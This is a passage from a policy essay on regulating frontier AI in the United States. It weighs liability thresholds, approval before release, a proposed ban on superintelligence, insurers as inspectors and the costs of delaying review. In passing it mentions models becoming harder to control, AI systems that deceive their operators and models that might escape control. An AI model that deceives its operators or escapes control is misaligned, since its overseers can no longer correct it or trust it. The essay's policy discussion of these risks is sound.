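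The $1 billion threshold is low compared with what a government could pay for. The requirement that the risk be imminent is a bigger problem for irreversible losses, because a model that was slowly becoming harder to control might not meet that requirement until it was too late. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. But a clear threshold also protects developers from officials who block a model on vague suspicion, a protection Anthropic had reason to want after the government's order in June.

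Regulators could abuse stronger powers. Mehta warns that a regulator could spy on developers' capabilities under cover of safety reporting, or punish companies that had fallen out of political favor. He recommends limits on how officials use the data, court review, and laws that expire unless Congress renews them.

Supporters of approval before release assume that evaluators can recognize an intolerable danger in time. Some members of Congress want a ban that would not depend on that judgment. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a September bill that would permanently outlaw AI far more capable than people. A ban makes most sense if there is a substantial chance of irreversible loss and no test could show that a system was safe. It would also give up any good such systems might do, and other countries would need to adopt similar bans.

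### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance could make developers safer even if it could not pay for the worst disaster. Trout describes how an insurer can monitor customers, charge careless ones more, and refuse to cover those that ignore its rules. Insurance reduces harm overall only when those efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

An insurer's interest in preventing losses stops at its policy limit. Suppose it has sold a developer $20 billion of cover against a disaster with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. Its expected loss is $20 million a year, so halving the risk is worth $10 million a year to the insurer, whether the disaster would do $20 billion of damage or end civilization. Private insurance therefore helps prevent irreparable losses only if the same precautions happen to prevent smaller ones. Better security might prevent both, but research into AI systems that deceive their operators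 might do little to reduce everyday claims.

The risk-priced fee that Trout proposed in 2024 would have no policy limit, but the government could not check the fee against past claims the way an insurer can for ordinary losses.

### The case against planning for the worst

Most AI failures may be ordinary, such as a faulty medical booking system or a coding assistant that deletes files. Companies and insurers can pay for those. Rules written with extinction in mind could delay useful systems without making anyone much safer. According to Claims Journal, David Sacks said America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, while the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong competitor. If American rules only moved frontier development abroad, they would not reduce the risk of a worldwide catastrophe.

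Heavy rules could also protect the largest companies from competition. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find the process much harder. One remedy is to exempt small companies. The Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, would apply only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would spare most startups, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's model is.

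If a new model is worth $100 billion a year to its users, a 30-day review costs them about $8 billion in lost benefits. If the worst the model could do is cause a $100 billion outage, the review is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of that outage by at least 8 percentage points, which few reviews would do. But if the model might kill everyone in the United States, a loss of $3,400 trillion at $10 million per life, the review is worthwhile if it cuts that chance by at least 1 in 400,000.

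The second figure helps explain why people who agree about the downsides of delay can still disagree about the rules. This kind of calculation also calls for care, because when the possible loss is that large, almost any restriction seems justified, even one that does no good. Supporters of a review still have to show that it would lower the risk. Opponents have to explain why the chance of an irreversible loss is small enough to ignore, or why other defenses would stop it.

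Narayanan and Kapoor offer such an explanation in their case for resilience, but it depends on AI spreading slowly. If AI spreads faster than they expect, there may be no later chance to tighten the rules.

Regulators could reduce the conflict by reserving the strictest rules for models that might escape control or help someone make a biological weapon, and leaving the rest to liability and insurance. This is harder when a single model can do many jobs, since the one that runs a clinic's booking system may also be able to design a virus.
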